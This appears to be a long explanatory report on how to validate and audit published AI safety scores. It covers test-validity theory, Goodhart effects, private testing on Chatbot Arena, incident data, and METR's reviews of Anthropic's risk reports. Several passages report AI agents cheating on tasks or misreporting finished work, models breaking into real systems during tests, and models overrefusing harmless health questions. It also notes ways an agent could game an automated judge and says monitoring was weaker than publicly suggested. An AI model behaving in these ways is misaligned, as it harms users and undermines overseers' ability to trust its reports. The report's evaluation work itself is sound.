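With WildChat, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, than in the rest. This is not surprising, as two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Artificial Analysis could use WildChat to check whether models with a high Safety Index also produce less prohibited content in ordinary chats. Gray Swan, whose score concerns agents, would need records of agents at work. OpenAI has such records from its own staff. It also built a tool simulator realistic enough that a detector model mistook the simulated session for the real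 one 49.5% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two rankings correlated at 0.97. This is convergent evidence, since neither ranking measures an outcome in real use. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also matters in Petri's high-stakes scenarios, or common faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, may dominate Petri's overall scores.

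### When a test aims at rare, severe failures

Many behavioural tests are not meant to predict average rates. A test of help with nerve agents, for example, deliberately uses requests that hardly any user makes. Simulating ordinary use is a poor replacement for such a test, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues themselves regard stress tests as essential for such cases.

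Failure rates in a stress test can be far from average rates in real use, which is a good reason not to require the two to match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both for harassment. The model failed on 17.8% of the difficult prompts, but the company estimated that it would produce harassing content in about 0.056% of ordinary replies, before any filters. The two rates differ by a factor of about 300, and the company warns readers not to take the first as typical of real traffic.

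The scorer should still show that the test situations can arise in real use. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in companies, links its tasks to public incidents, but states that these incidents do not establish how often such things happen. The scorer should also show that the ranking holds when the situations do arise. Few real conversations contain, say, a determined attempt to get round a refusal, so the scorer or a developer can search for those that do and check whether the models that failed more often in the test also fail more often there.

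To turn a failure rate into a risk, a buyer also needs to know how often the tested situation occurs in use. If a model complies with 10% of misuse attempts, it can be expected to fail once per 100,000 conversations in an app where one conversation in 10,000 is such an attempt, and 100 times in an app where one in 100 is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of calculation and shows that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they imply. Risk also depends on how severe the harm is, but only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in the paper distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

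Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. This might suit a test made of ordinary requests, but it does not suit a stress test, as the harassment figures show.

If a model never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper limit), or 1% after 300 runs. That limit applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI likewise states, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

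### Has anyone checked a score against incidents?

No scorer appears to have published a comparison between its ranking of models and the recorded incidents those models caused, although such incidents seem like an obvious criterion for severe failures.

The closest thing to such a test is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), which compares a well-known ranking of security risks with 6,639 classified incidents. About 95% of these are software vulnerabilities and the rest are reports of harm, so even a perfect match would provide little evidence about which model behaves best. The classification is also questionable, since it reproduced only 26% of the original labels in a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents.

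According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), two general databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, held 1,460 and 9,218 incidents, but both miss many harms because people don't report them. The OECD uses language models to decide what counts as an incident. MIT uses them to classify incidents already reported, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the models sometimes invent details. If a scorer's judge is a similar model, the score and the criterion may share some errors.

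*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation group METR, is closer to what Gray Swan measures. But 18 of its incidents, which METR chose because they were interesting, come from its own capability tests rather than real use, so a scorer would have to remove them. The list also includes 24 incidents from public documents, and most of these are probably from real use, but 24 is very few to divide among 20 models.

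Above all, a count of incidents means little without a measure of how much each model is used. Suppose model A caused 50 incidents in a billion conversations and model B caused 10 in 50 million. B has fewer incidents but four times the rate. Developers know how much people use their models and could share those figures with scorers in confidence. The rates would also need adjusting for press coverage, since journalists probably write more about the best-known models.

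### When there is no outcome to compare with

Some scorers will not find a usable criterion. The makers of SimpleAudit, for example, leave it to the deploying organisation to show that a score reflects safety in use. Economists have a similar difficulty when they ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as cleaner rivers. To check the answers, economists test whether they change when they should, and in the right direction. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes the same approach for language models.

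In one study, researchers gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised households on whether to vote for a clean-up policy at a given yearly tax. The policies, regions and incomes varied, and the models cast 16,200 votes in total. Economic theory predicts some patterns in these votes even if nobody knows the right price. Support should fall as the tax rises, a policy that delivers everything another does and more should be worth at least as much, and richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones.

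Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest test. In the first round, for a household with an income of $75,000, it voted yes all 600 times, even at a cost of $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often valued cleaning up a whole region less than cleaning up only the small part where the household lived. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score. But a model can pass these tests without giving accurate valuations. On average, Claude Sonnet 5's valuations were about four times those of the people in the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were about six times as high.

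A scorer could make similar predictions about refusals. A model should refuse more often as the possible harm increases. It should refuse a harmful request at least as often when the request also asks for further dangerous details. Changing the user's name should make no difference. A model that refuses everything would pass the last two tests, just as Haiku, which always answered yes, could hardly violate the predictions about scope, so the scorer should begin with the first. A failure would count against the score's interpretation, but these tests can't show whether the score predicts behaviour in real use.

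Economists usually check whether people pay what they said they would. A model never pays, so Alexander and Kling suggest checking whether it does what it says it would do. In Gray Swan's disk-cleaning scenario, a scorer could ask an agent whether it would delete a file that another team was using, then give it the task in a sandbox. This would still be a test, but it would measure the agent's actions rather than its stated intentions.

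## Examining what publishing the score does

A score that predicts behaviour in real use well can still do harm once it is public. Developers who want a better rank may make their models refuse too many requests, and buyers may skip their own tests because a model did well in someone else's. The *Standards* include such consequences among their five sources of validity evidence, but test theorists disagree about whether consequences should count as validity evidence.

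### Do effects count as part of validity?

Samuel Messick counted the effects of testing as part of validity, but did not think every bad effect makes a test invalid. He was mainly concerned with effects caused by a fault in the measurement. Lorrie Shepard went further in *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity* (1997), arguing that validating the use of a test means checking whether that use achieves its purpose and what side effects it has.

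W. James Popham took the opposite side in *Consequential Validity*, published the same year. He wanted test makers and users to study the effects of testing, but thought that calling this validity would confuse people, since a score can be accurate even if someone misuses it. Gregory Cizek's *Defining and Distinguishing Validity* (2012) separates what a score means from whether a particular use of it is justified. The second question involves costs, alternatives and ethics, and good evidence on one question can't make up for poor evidence on the other.

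Both sides therefore want someone to study the effects of publishing a score, but they disagree about whether a scorer can call the score valid before anyone has studied them.

The 2014 *Standards* take a position in between. A harmful effect counts against validity if it can be traced to construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a hiring test may have a fault of this kind if it rejects good applicants because it demands advanced reading for a job that needs very little. Another test may predict job performance well but annoy applicants, who find its questions intrusive. An employer might drop it for that reason, but the annoyance doesn't make its scores less valid.

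The claimed benefits of using a score need their own evidence. The slides that introduced the edition (Camara, 2014, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*) distinguish the validity of an interpretation from the "theory of action" behind a use, meaning the reasons for expecting the use to do good. For example, a school district might keep children with low readiness scores out of kindergarten. Even if the scores correctly predict how children would perform there, the policy could be a mistake, because the children kept out might benefit most from attending.

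Artificial Analysis wants its December index to help people choose suitable models. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan's December tracker is meant to help developers agree on common safety standards and help companies assess risks. Evidence that the scores are accurate would not show that publishing them has these effects.

### A refusal score and harmless health questions

Suppose that, in the year after a refusal ranking appears, the ranked models go from refusing 4% of harmless health questions to refusing 12%. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is safe for a child now sometimes gets no answer. (The numbers are invented.)

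If the ranking caused the rise, Shepard would count the rise against the validity of using the score to improve models. Popham and Cizek could still accept the score as an accurate measure of refusal and treat the rise as a reason to change or withdraw the ranking. Under the *Standards*, the scorer first has to find out how the ranking caused the rise.

| What the scorer finds | Does it count against validity? | What to change |
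|---|---|---|
| The score claims to balance refusing and answering, but the test has no harmless health questions | Yes, because of construct underrepresentation | Add such questions |
| The judge treats ordinary advice about medicines as help with self-harm, so models gain points by refusing to give it | Yes, because of construct-irrelevant variance | Correct the judge |
| The score claims only to measure refusal of harmful requests, and does so accurately, but developers overreact | No | Add a second score, or reconsider publishing |

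The approach in the *Standards* is the most useful of the three here, because scorers can use it to identify what to repair. But its verdict depends on how the scorer words the claim. A scorer could move from the first row to the third just by claiming less, and parents would get as many refusals as before. Cizek's second question, whether the use is justified, therefore still needs an answer.

The harmless requests in the Safety Index partly protect against this problem, but they cover the same harm types as the harmful ones. A model might therefore lose points for refusing to discuss suicide prevention but not for refusing questions about children's doses.

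With the earlier illustrative weight of two thirds on refusals, a developer also raises the score if the share of harmless requests answered falls by less than two percentage points for each extra percentage point of harmful requests refused. For example, if the share of harmful requests refused rose from 90% to 93% and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 95% to 90%, the score would rise from 91.7 to 92.0.

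### A procedure for studying effects

A scorer can plan the study in five steps, the first four of them before publication.

1. List the users and their decisions. Developers decide which version to release, buyers which model to use, and regulators whom to inspect.
2. Write down the expected chain of effects, from publication to the benefit.
3. Name the misuses that are easy to foresee, and warn users about them.
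4. Choose an indicator for each link and each misuse, measure it, and decide how large a change would require action.
5. Review the indicators after release, on dates fixed in advance, and correct or withdraw the score if necessary.

For the refusal ranking, the plan might look like this:

| Expected effect or foreseeable misuse | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Developers respond to the ranking | Changes that developers attribute to it in their release notes |
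| Models refuse more harmful requests | Refusal rates on new requests that no developer has seen |
| Fewer people get harmful help in real use | Rates in developers' logs |
| Misuse: developers make models refuse too much | Refusal rates on harmless questions, including health |
| Misuse: buyers treat a high rank as clearance | Share of buyers who still run their own tests |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* is one existing test for excessive refusal. Its 450 prompts include harmless ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them. The lab marks the test as saturated, which suggests it no longer separates the best models well. It could still reveal a sudden rise in refusals, but a scorer concerned about health would need to add health questions.

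A change after publication doesn't prove that the ranking caused it, because developers also respond to lawsuits, new laws and customers. Comparing topics inside and outside the ranking can help to estimate its effect. If refusals of harmless questions rise by eight percentage points for health, which the ranking covers, and by three for tax, which it doesn't, the ranking might account for about five points. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which the scorer can check against earlier years.

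### Training toward the score

Developers can raise a score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens. The examples here apply that classification to a refusal score.

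| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The top score is partly luck, so the top model is usually less good than it looks |
| Extremal | Among ordinary models, more refusals mean more care, but a model that refuses everything is not careful |
| Causal | A developer trains the model to begin with an apology, which the judge counts as a refusal, and the harmful details follow anyway |
| Adversarial | A developer trains on copies of the test requests to get a good rank |

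Ulurmak and Kurban warn against identifying a type from its symptoms alone. A rising refusal score is consistent with all four types and with a real improvement.

Private test items, such as Gray Swan's, make the adversarial kind harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its capability index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or private answers, but four of the five parts of its Safety Index come from public evaluations. Developers can still train on requests similar to the private items, which is unobjectionable if it also improves behaviour in real use.

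### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also improve a published score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, the chat ranking run by the company now called Arena. A statistical model turns users' blind votes between pairs of answers into a rating for each model. The rating measures users' preferences, not safety, but developers can select results in the same way with any score they can see before deciding what to release.

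*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers tested several versions privately and published only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions in the chat ranking, Google had 10 and academic labs had none. Meta released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. The paper discloses that many of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

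The team then submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated how much a provider could gain. One passage of the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. More versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so neither figure is safe to quote.

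Private testing also lets providers collect users' prompts, which they can train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also objected that the training experiment did not show a gain in the ranking itself, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model.

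The version of Llama 4 in the ranking caused a separate dispute. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking. Until then, readers could easily have taken the score as evidence about the downloadable version, which Arena had not yet rated.

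A year later, some of the rules had changed. The table compares the paper's requests with the 30 April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Request by Singh and colleagues | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Results for unreleased models go privately to the provider, which can also withdraw a model during testing |
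| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit. Providers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| List all the models removed from the comparisons | Adopted, with a public list |

Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release. The operator had first promised this label only when a provider tested more than 10 versions in parallel. If a provider wants a score published shortly before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

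### How lucky is the best of 27?

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below *x* standard errors, the chance that all 27 are below *x* is

Φ(x)²⁷.

This equals one half when *x* is about 1.95. The highest of the 27 scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high. On average, it is about 2.0 standard errors too high.

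| Equally good variants tested | Expected error of the best score (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Reporting a confidence interval does not solve the problem. The 95% interval for a single model lies entirely above the true value only 2.5% of the time, but the interval for the highest-scoring of 27 models does so about half the time (1 − 0.975²⁷).

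The two copies of the Cohere model had standard errors of about 11 points, judging by their intervals. With that much error, the best of 27 versions would score about 22 points too high. The operator's estimate of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which would make the best of 27 about 10 points too high. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many votes each version receives.

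The 17-point gap between the two copies was only about 1.1 times its standard error, so the operator is right that it was ordinary noise. But a provider that publishes the higher of the two scores still benefits from that noise.

The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* fairly points out, in the operator's defence, that variants usually differ in quality and that helping a developer find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a standard error of 11, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 30 points above the average variant, and a little under half of that lead would be real. With a standard error of 5, the lead would be about 22 points, and four fifths of it would be real.

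According to the note, the bias also fades as new votes come in, because these are based on new prompts. A safety test with fixed scenarios doesn't have this advantage. Rerunning the scenarios would remove the luck of single runs, but a variant that happens to suit those 25 scenarios would keep its lead. The scorer needs to test the chosen variant on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

For a cheating rate, the error lowers the score, which makes the model look better. If 27 variants would each cheat in 20% of runs and the standard error is three percentage points, the best-scoring variant will score about 14% on average.

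Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. This policy prevents a developer from hiding a released model's score. Since the company also sells private evaluations, a buyer should ask whether developers can test unreleased versions on the same scenarios, and how many they have tested.

Selective publication can affect written reviews too. Under some agreements, an outside team examines a developer's models from the inside, but an exit clause lets the developer withhold the findings from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the public may then learn only that a review took place. It also describes a better arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring their approval before publication.

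### What buyers and the public conclude

Buyers are likely to treat a narrow score as proof of general safety because this saves work. A company might require a Safety Index of at least 85 from any model it uses, then let an agent with a score of 90 manage its files. The index doesn't yet cover malicious tool calls, so the requirement doesn't screen for the most obvious risk. If the company stopped testing agents itself because of the index, the index has made it less safe, even if every score is accurate. A scorer can check for this by asking subscribers which tests they dropped after they started using the score.

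Claims tend to become stronger as people repeat them in public debate. Gray Swan's cheating rates describe 25 scenarios of ordinary work. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, adds that these problems arise where the stakes are higher. This extrapolation may be true. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. That makes the extrapolation plausible, but it does not show that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is more dangerous in a hospital than one with 4%. A scorer can track this misuse by reading, say, the first 50 news reports about its ranking and counting those that claim more than the test supports.

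### Do developers act on outside findings?

Scorers often justify publication by arguing that it pushes developers to fix problems. Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, 2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

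For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that it explicitly attributed to the finding. The team found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of findings without a documented response may include some that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. If companies had dealt with half of these 154 findings, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest reports. On the other hand, a company that credits an evaluator might have made the same change anyway, so the 25 documented responses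 don't prove that evaluations cause improvements. Few of the findings are likely to have been rankings like the two December scores, and a ranking could put more or less pressure on developers than a single report.

The study does show that outsiders can seldom verify whether publishing a finding led to a fix. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a remedy for formal assessments. The company would document what it did and why, and submit this record to the assessor and an oversight body. The assessor would then retest the system in the contexts where people use it, and check whether the correction had made anything else worse. If the company had corrected a model's refusals, that check should include harmless health questions.

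## Auditing a rating whose methods are not public

Buyers often have to judge a score without seeing the test items, the grading instructions or the transcripts. They can check some things from the published figures, and an auditor with more access can check much more. Before each test, the auditor should decide which results would count against the rating, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards.

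### Checks that need only the published scores

The simplest check is whether a published rate is arithmetically possible. A rate based on a known number of runs can take only certain values. This is how the steps of 0.8 percentage points in Gray Swan's scores showed that each score rests on more than 125 runs. If no whole number of runs could produce a published rate, and neither weighting nor exclusions explain it, the scorer has made a mistake or described the method wrongly.

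Auditors can sometimes work out a weight that the scorer has not published. Suppose a scorer gives each model's refusal rate on harmful requests (R), its compliance rate on harmless ones (C) and the combined score (S). If S is a weighted arithmetic mean, the weight on refusals is

w = (S − C) / (R − C),

and every model should give the same answer. In this invented example, two models don't:

| | R | C | S | Weight if the mean is arithmetic | Weight if it is harmonic |
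|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 84.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 75 | 95 | 79.2 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Rounding to one decimal place could change each estimate by only about 0.005, so the scorer can't be using an arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean with a weight of 0.75 fits both models. The same method works for a composite with more parts. With five parts, five models are normally enough to solve for the weights, and the remaining models can be used to test the solution. If no formula of the kind the scorer describes reproduces the published scores, that counts against the rating.

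Three other checks also need only published figures.

| Check | How to do it | Result that would count against the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Compare archived copies of the ranking | An old model's score moves by more than the margin of error, and the scorer has announced no change of test, judge or model |
| Plausible weights | Recalculate the ranking with every weight that fits the scorer's stated reasons | The scorer presents a clear winner, but the lead changes within that range, as in the earlier example with its threshold of 0.76 |
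| Agreement with other raters | Compare rankings of the same models | The score agrees poorly with tests of the same behaviour, and unreliability does not explain the gap |

Poor agreement between two raters doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether either is. The auditor has to find out where the disagreement comes from.

### Where disagreement between raters comes from

Finance researchers have studied this problem for longer. Investors buy ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Like "safety", good corporate conduct is a contested idea with many parts. In an early analysis that MIT Sloan reported, ratings from five ESG raters had an average correlation of 0.61.

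Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement among six raters to its sources. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into one common set of categories, so that they could compare like with like, and split the disagreement into three parts:

- *Measurement* accounted for 56%. Two raters cover the same category but assess it differently, for example by looking at a company's policies or at how often incidents happen.
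- *Scope* accounted for 38%. One rater includes a category that the other leaves out.
- *Weights* accounted for 6%. The raters disagree about how much each category matters.

An auditor can make a simple version of this split for language models if both scorers publish results by category. The numbers here are invented.

| Category | Scorer 1 | Weight | Scorer 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 50% | 75 | 50% |
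| Honesty | 70 | 50% | 60 | 30% |
| Privacy | not tested | none | 40 | 20% |
| Total | 80.0 | | 63.5 | |

The totals differ by 16.5 points. If Scorer 1 kept its weights but used Scorer 2's results for refusal and honesty, its total would fall by 12.5 points to 67.5. Weighting refusal and honesty five to three, as Scorer 2 does, would then raise the total by 1.9 points, and adding privacy would lower it by 5.9. These amounts depend somewhat on the order of the steps. Measurement is the largest source of the difference, so the auditor should look first at how the two scorers test refusal and honesty.

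Differences in weights explain, on average, only 6% of the disagreement between ESG ratings. If behavioural scores are similar, publishing their weights would explain little of the disagreement between scorers, and readers would learn more from the category results and the grading rules. The low average is no reason to keep the weights secret, because they can still decide which model ranks first when the leading models are close.

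Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced the company's marks in separate categories. Sunkavalli looked for a similar halo effect in essay graders.

More agreement between ratings is not always better. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome, so they will continue to diverge. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also find that the ratings carry some signal despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. For language models, too, it seems better to standardise what scorers disclose than to require them all to use one test.

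### Experiments with submitted models

An auditor who can submit models can run experiments on the rating. The simplest experiment is to submit the same model twice under different names, as Singh and colleagues did with a Cohere model in Chatbot Arena.

Both copies face the same scenarios, so their scores should differ only through chance variation in runs and grades. In the earlier worked example, with 1,000 runs per model and a within-scenario correlation of 0.3, two copies that each cheat in about 4.1% of runs should differ by less than 1.5 percentage points in 95% of trials. A larger gap would be evidence against the published precision, although one pair in 20 would exceed the limit by chance. With several pairs, the auditor can also assign a famous developer's name to one copy in each pair at random. If the copies with the famous name regularly score better, something other than behaviour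 is affecting the grades.

An auditor can test whether a score changes when it should by submitting models with known differences. For a refusal test, the auditor could take an open-weight model that refuses every harmful request and a copy with its refusals removed, then send a random share of the scorer's requests to the altered copy. If the altered copy always complies, the true compliance rate equals that share, so the auditor knows it in advance. The last column below uses the error rates of the poor judge from the earlier example, which caught 25% of violations and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean runs.

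| Share of requests sent to the altered copy | Rate reported by a perfect judge | Rate reported by the poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 6.7% |

With the poor judge, the reported rate rises by only about 0.23 points for each point the real rate rises. This slope equals the share of violations the judge catches minus its false-alarm rate. Extending the line to a real rate of zero gives the false-alarm rate, so the auditor can estimate both error rates without seeing any transcripts. With 1,000 independent requests at each level, the slope would be accurate to within about 0.13, enough to tell this judge from a good one. A slope well below 1 counts against any claim about a model's actual rate.

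The auditor can also vary features that should not affect the score. For example, one version of a model could give longer answers with the same content. An agent could add a sentence to its final report saying that it followed every rule, without changing anything else it did. If the score changed by more than it usually differs between identical copies, that would count against the rating, unless the feature is part of what the score is said to measure.

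The scorer should not know which submissions belong to the audit, because it might grade them more carefully than usual. These experiments don't check whether the test items represent real use, so a scorer could pass all of them with 25 badly chosen scenarios.

### Audits with confidential access

Some questions can be answered only from the scorer's own records.

| Test | Result that would count against the rating |
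|---|---|
| Regrade a random sample of transcripts | The error rate could be high enough to change the published conclusion |
| Recalculate the score from the stored grades | Any difference beyond rounding |
| Rerun the whole pipeline on one model | A change larger than the published margin of error allows |
| Inspect the excluded runs | They contain more misconduct than the others, or the scorer excluded more runs for some models without good reason |

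For the first test, the auditor draws transcripts at random and has people grade them without seeing the original grades, following the steps for validating a judge. If none of 300 original grades is wrong, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same rule used earlier for models that never fail. An error rate of 1% would give only a 5% chance of drawing 300 correct grades (0.99³⁰⁰). One error in 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need 473 grades with only that one error to bring the limit back below 1%.

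An error rate below 1% matters little for Grok 4.7, whose cheating rate is 50.9%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is only 0.8%, so the errors could outnumber the reported cases. For a model like Astra, the auditor should sample flagged and unflagged runs separately. If Astra had 1,000 runs, as assumed in the earlier example, the judge would have flagged eight. The auditor could read all eight and 300 of the other 992. Even if the judge had graded all of those correctly, the unread runs could still include about eight cases of cheating at the same level of confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

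These calculations assume that the sample comes from all the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which some were missing. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a further set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

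No random sample from the original list, however large, could have included the fourth case. An auditor should therefore sample from the most basic records available, such as the log of calls to each model, and check that the number of transcripts matches the number of runs.

A random sample of 300 of the 141,000 transcripts would also have had only a 0.6% chance of including any of the three incidents. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still do so one time in 16. An outside auditor could test the search better by hiding more known cases among the transcripts.

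Auditors need to check excluded runs separately because dropping them can change a rate considerably. If an agent runs 1,000 times and the scorer drops 100 runs that timed out, cheating in 8 of the remaining 900 gives a published rate of 0.9%. If the agent also cheated in 30 of the dropped runs, the rate for all 1,000 is 3.8%.

### What a scorer has good reason to hide

Scorers have a strong case for keeping test items private, because developers could otherwise train on them, but a weaker case for hiding other parts of the method.

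| Material | What a developer could do with it | What the scorer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Train on the answers | Retired items and a random sample of current ones |
| Grading rules | Train the model to satisfy the judge's wording | Definitions and borderline examples, with the exact judge prompt reserved for reviewers |
| Weights | Work hardest on the parts that count most | The exact formula |
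| Error rates | Very little | Miss and false-alarm rates for each model |

Under the *Standards*, developers of automated scoring should document what answers at each score level look like and explain the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. The accompanying comment acknowledges that companies often treat their algorithms as proprietary, and that full disclosure might help people raise their scores without improving at what the test measures. In such cases, developers should describe the algorithm's general characteristics and may have independent experts review it under a confidentiality agreement.

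This is a reasonable compromise for the exact wording of a judge's instructions, because a developer could train a model to produce phrases the judge likes. That risk doesn't justify hiding the definition of cheating, since buyers can't interpret the score without it. Publishing the weight of each part of the score lets developers choose where to put their effort, but if the parts are well measured, that effort improves the behaviour the scorer said was important. Hiding error rates doesn't stop developers from training on the test. A scorer might still fear that competitors will copy its methods, but it should say that this reason is commercial.

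Sample items help readers understand a test if the scorer picks them at random. A scorer who picks them by hand will probably choose the clearest cases. The samples can also help detect training on the test. If models do about equally well on the samples and the hidden items at first, but much better on the samples a year later, developers have probably trained on the samples or close copies.

*Escrow* means depositing the items, grading rules, judge version, raw results and code with a third party on the day of publication. The scorer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters the contents. Once the items are retired, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the files are the ones deposited. Escrow prevents undisclosed changes to the method after publication, but someone still has to read the files to judge whether the method was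 any good.

### How private evidence changed METR's judgement

Reviews of a developer's safety report show how much an independent reader can learn from private material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other things, the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm because their goals or behaviour conflict with the company's intentions. Anthropic judged this risk to be low. It published a redacted version of the report and let METR read the internal version.

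Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

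Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict while trusting the monitoring too much. That excess trust matters for the next model, which will probably be more capable and may have the same monitoring.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*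 (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty around a number that readers were likely to treat as a limit. A scorer makes the same omission when it publishes "passes the 85-point standard" for a model that scored 85.2 with a margin of error of three points.

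METR's terms have varied a good deal within one year.

| Assessment | What METR could see | The developer's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* | Non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Companies could redact, and could leave without any public notice | None important to the conclusions, except where the report notes them |
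| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact it | None |
| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

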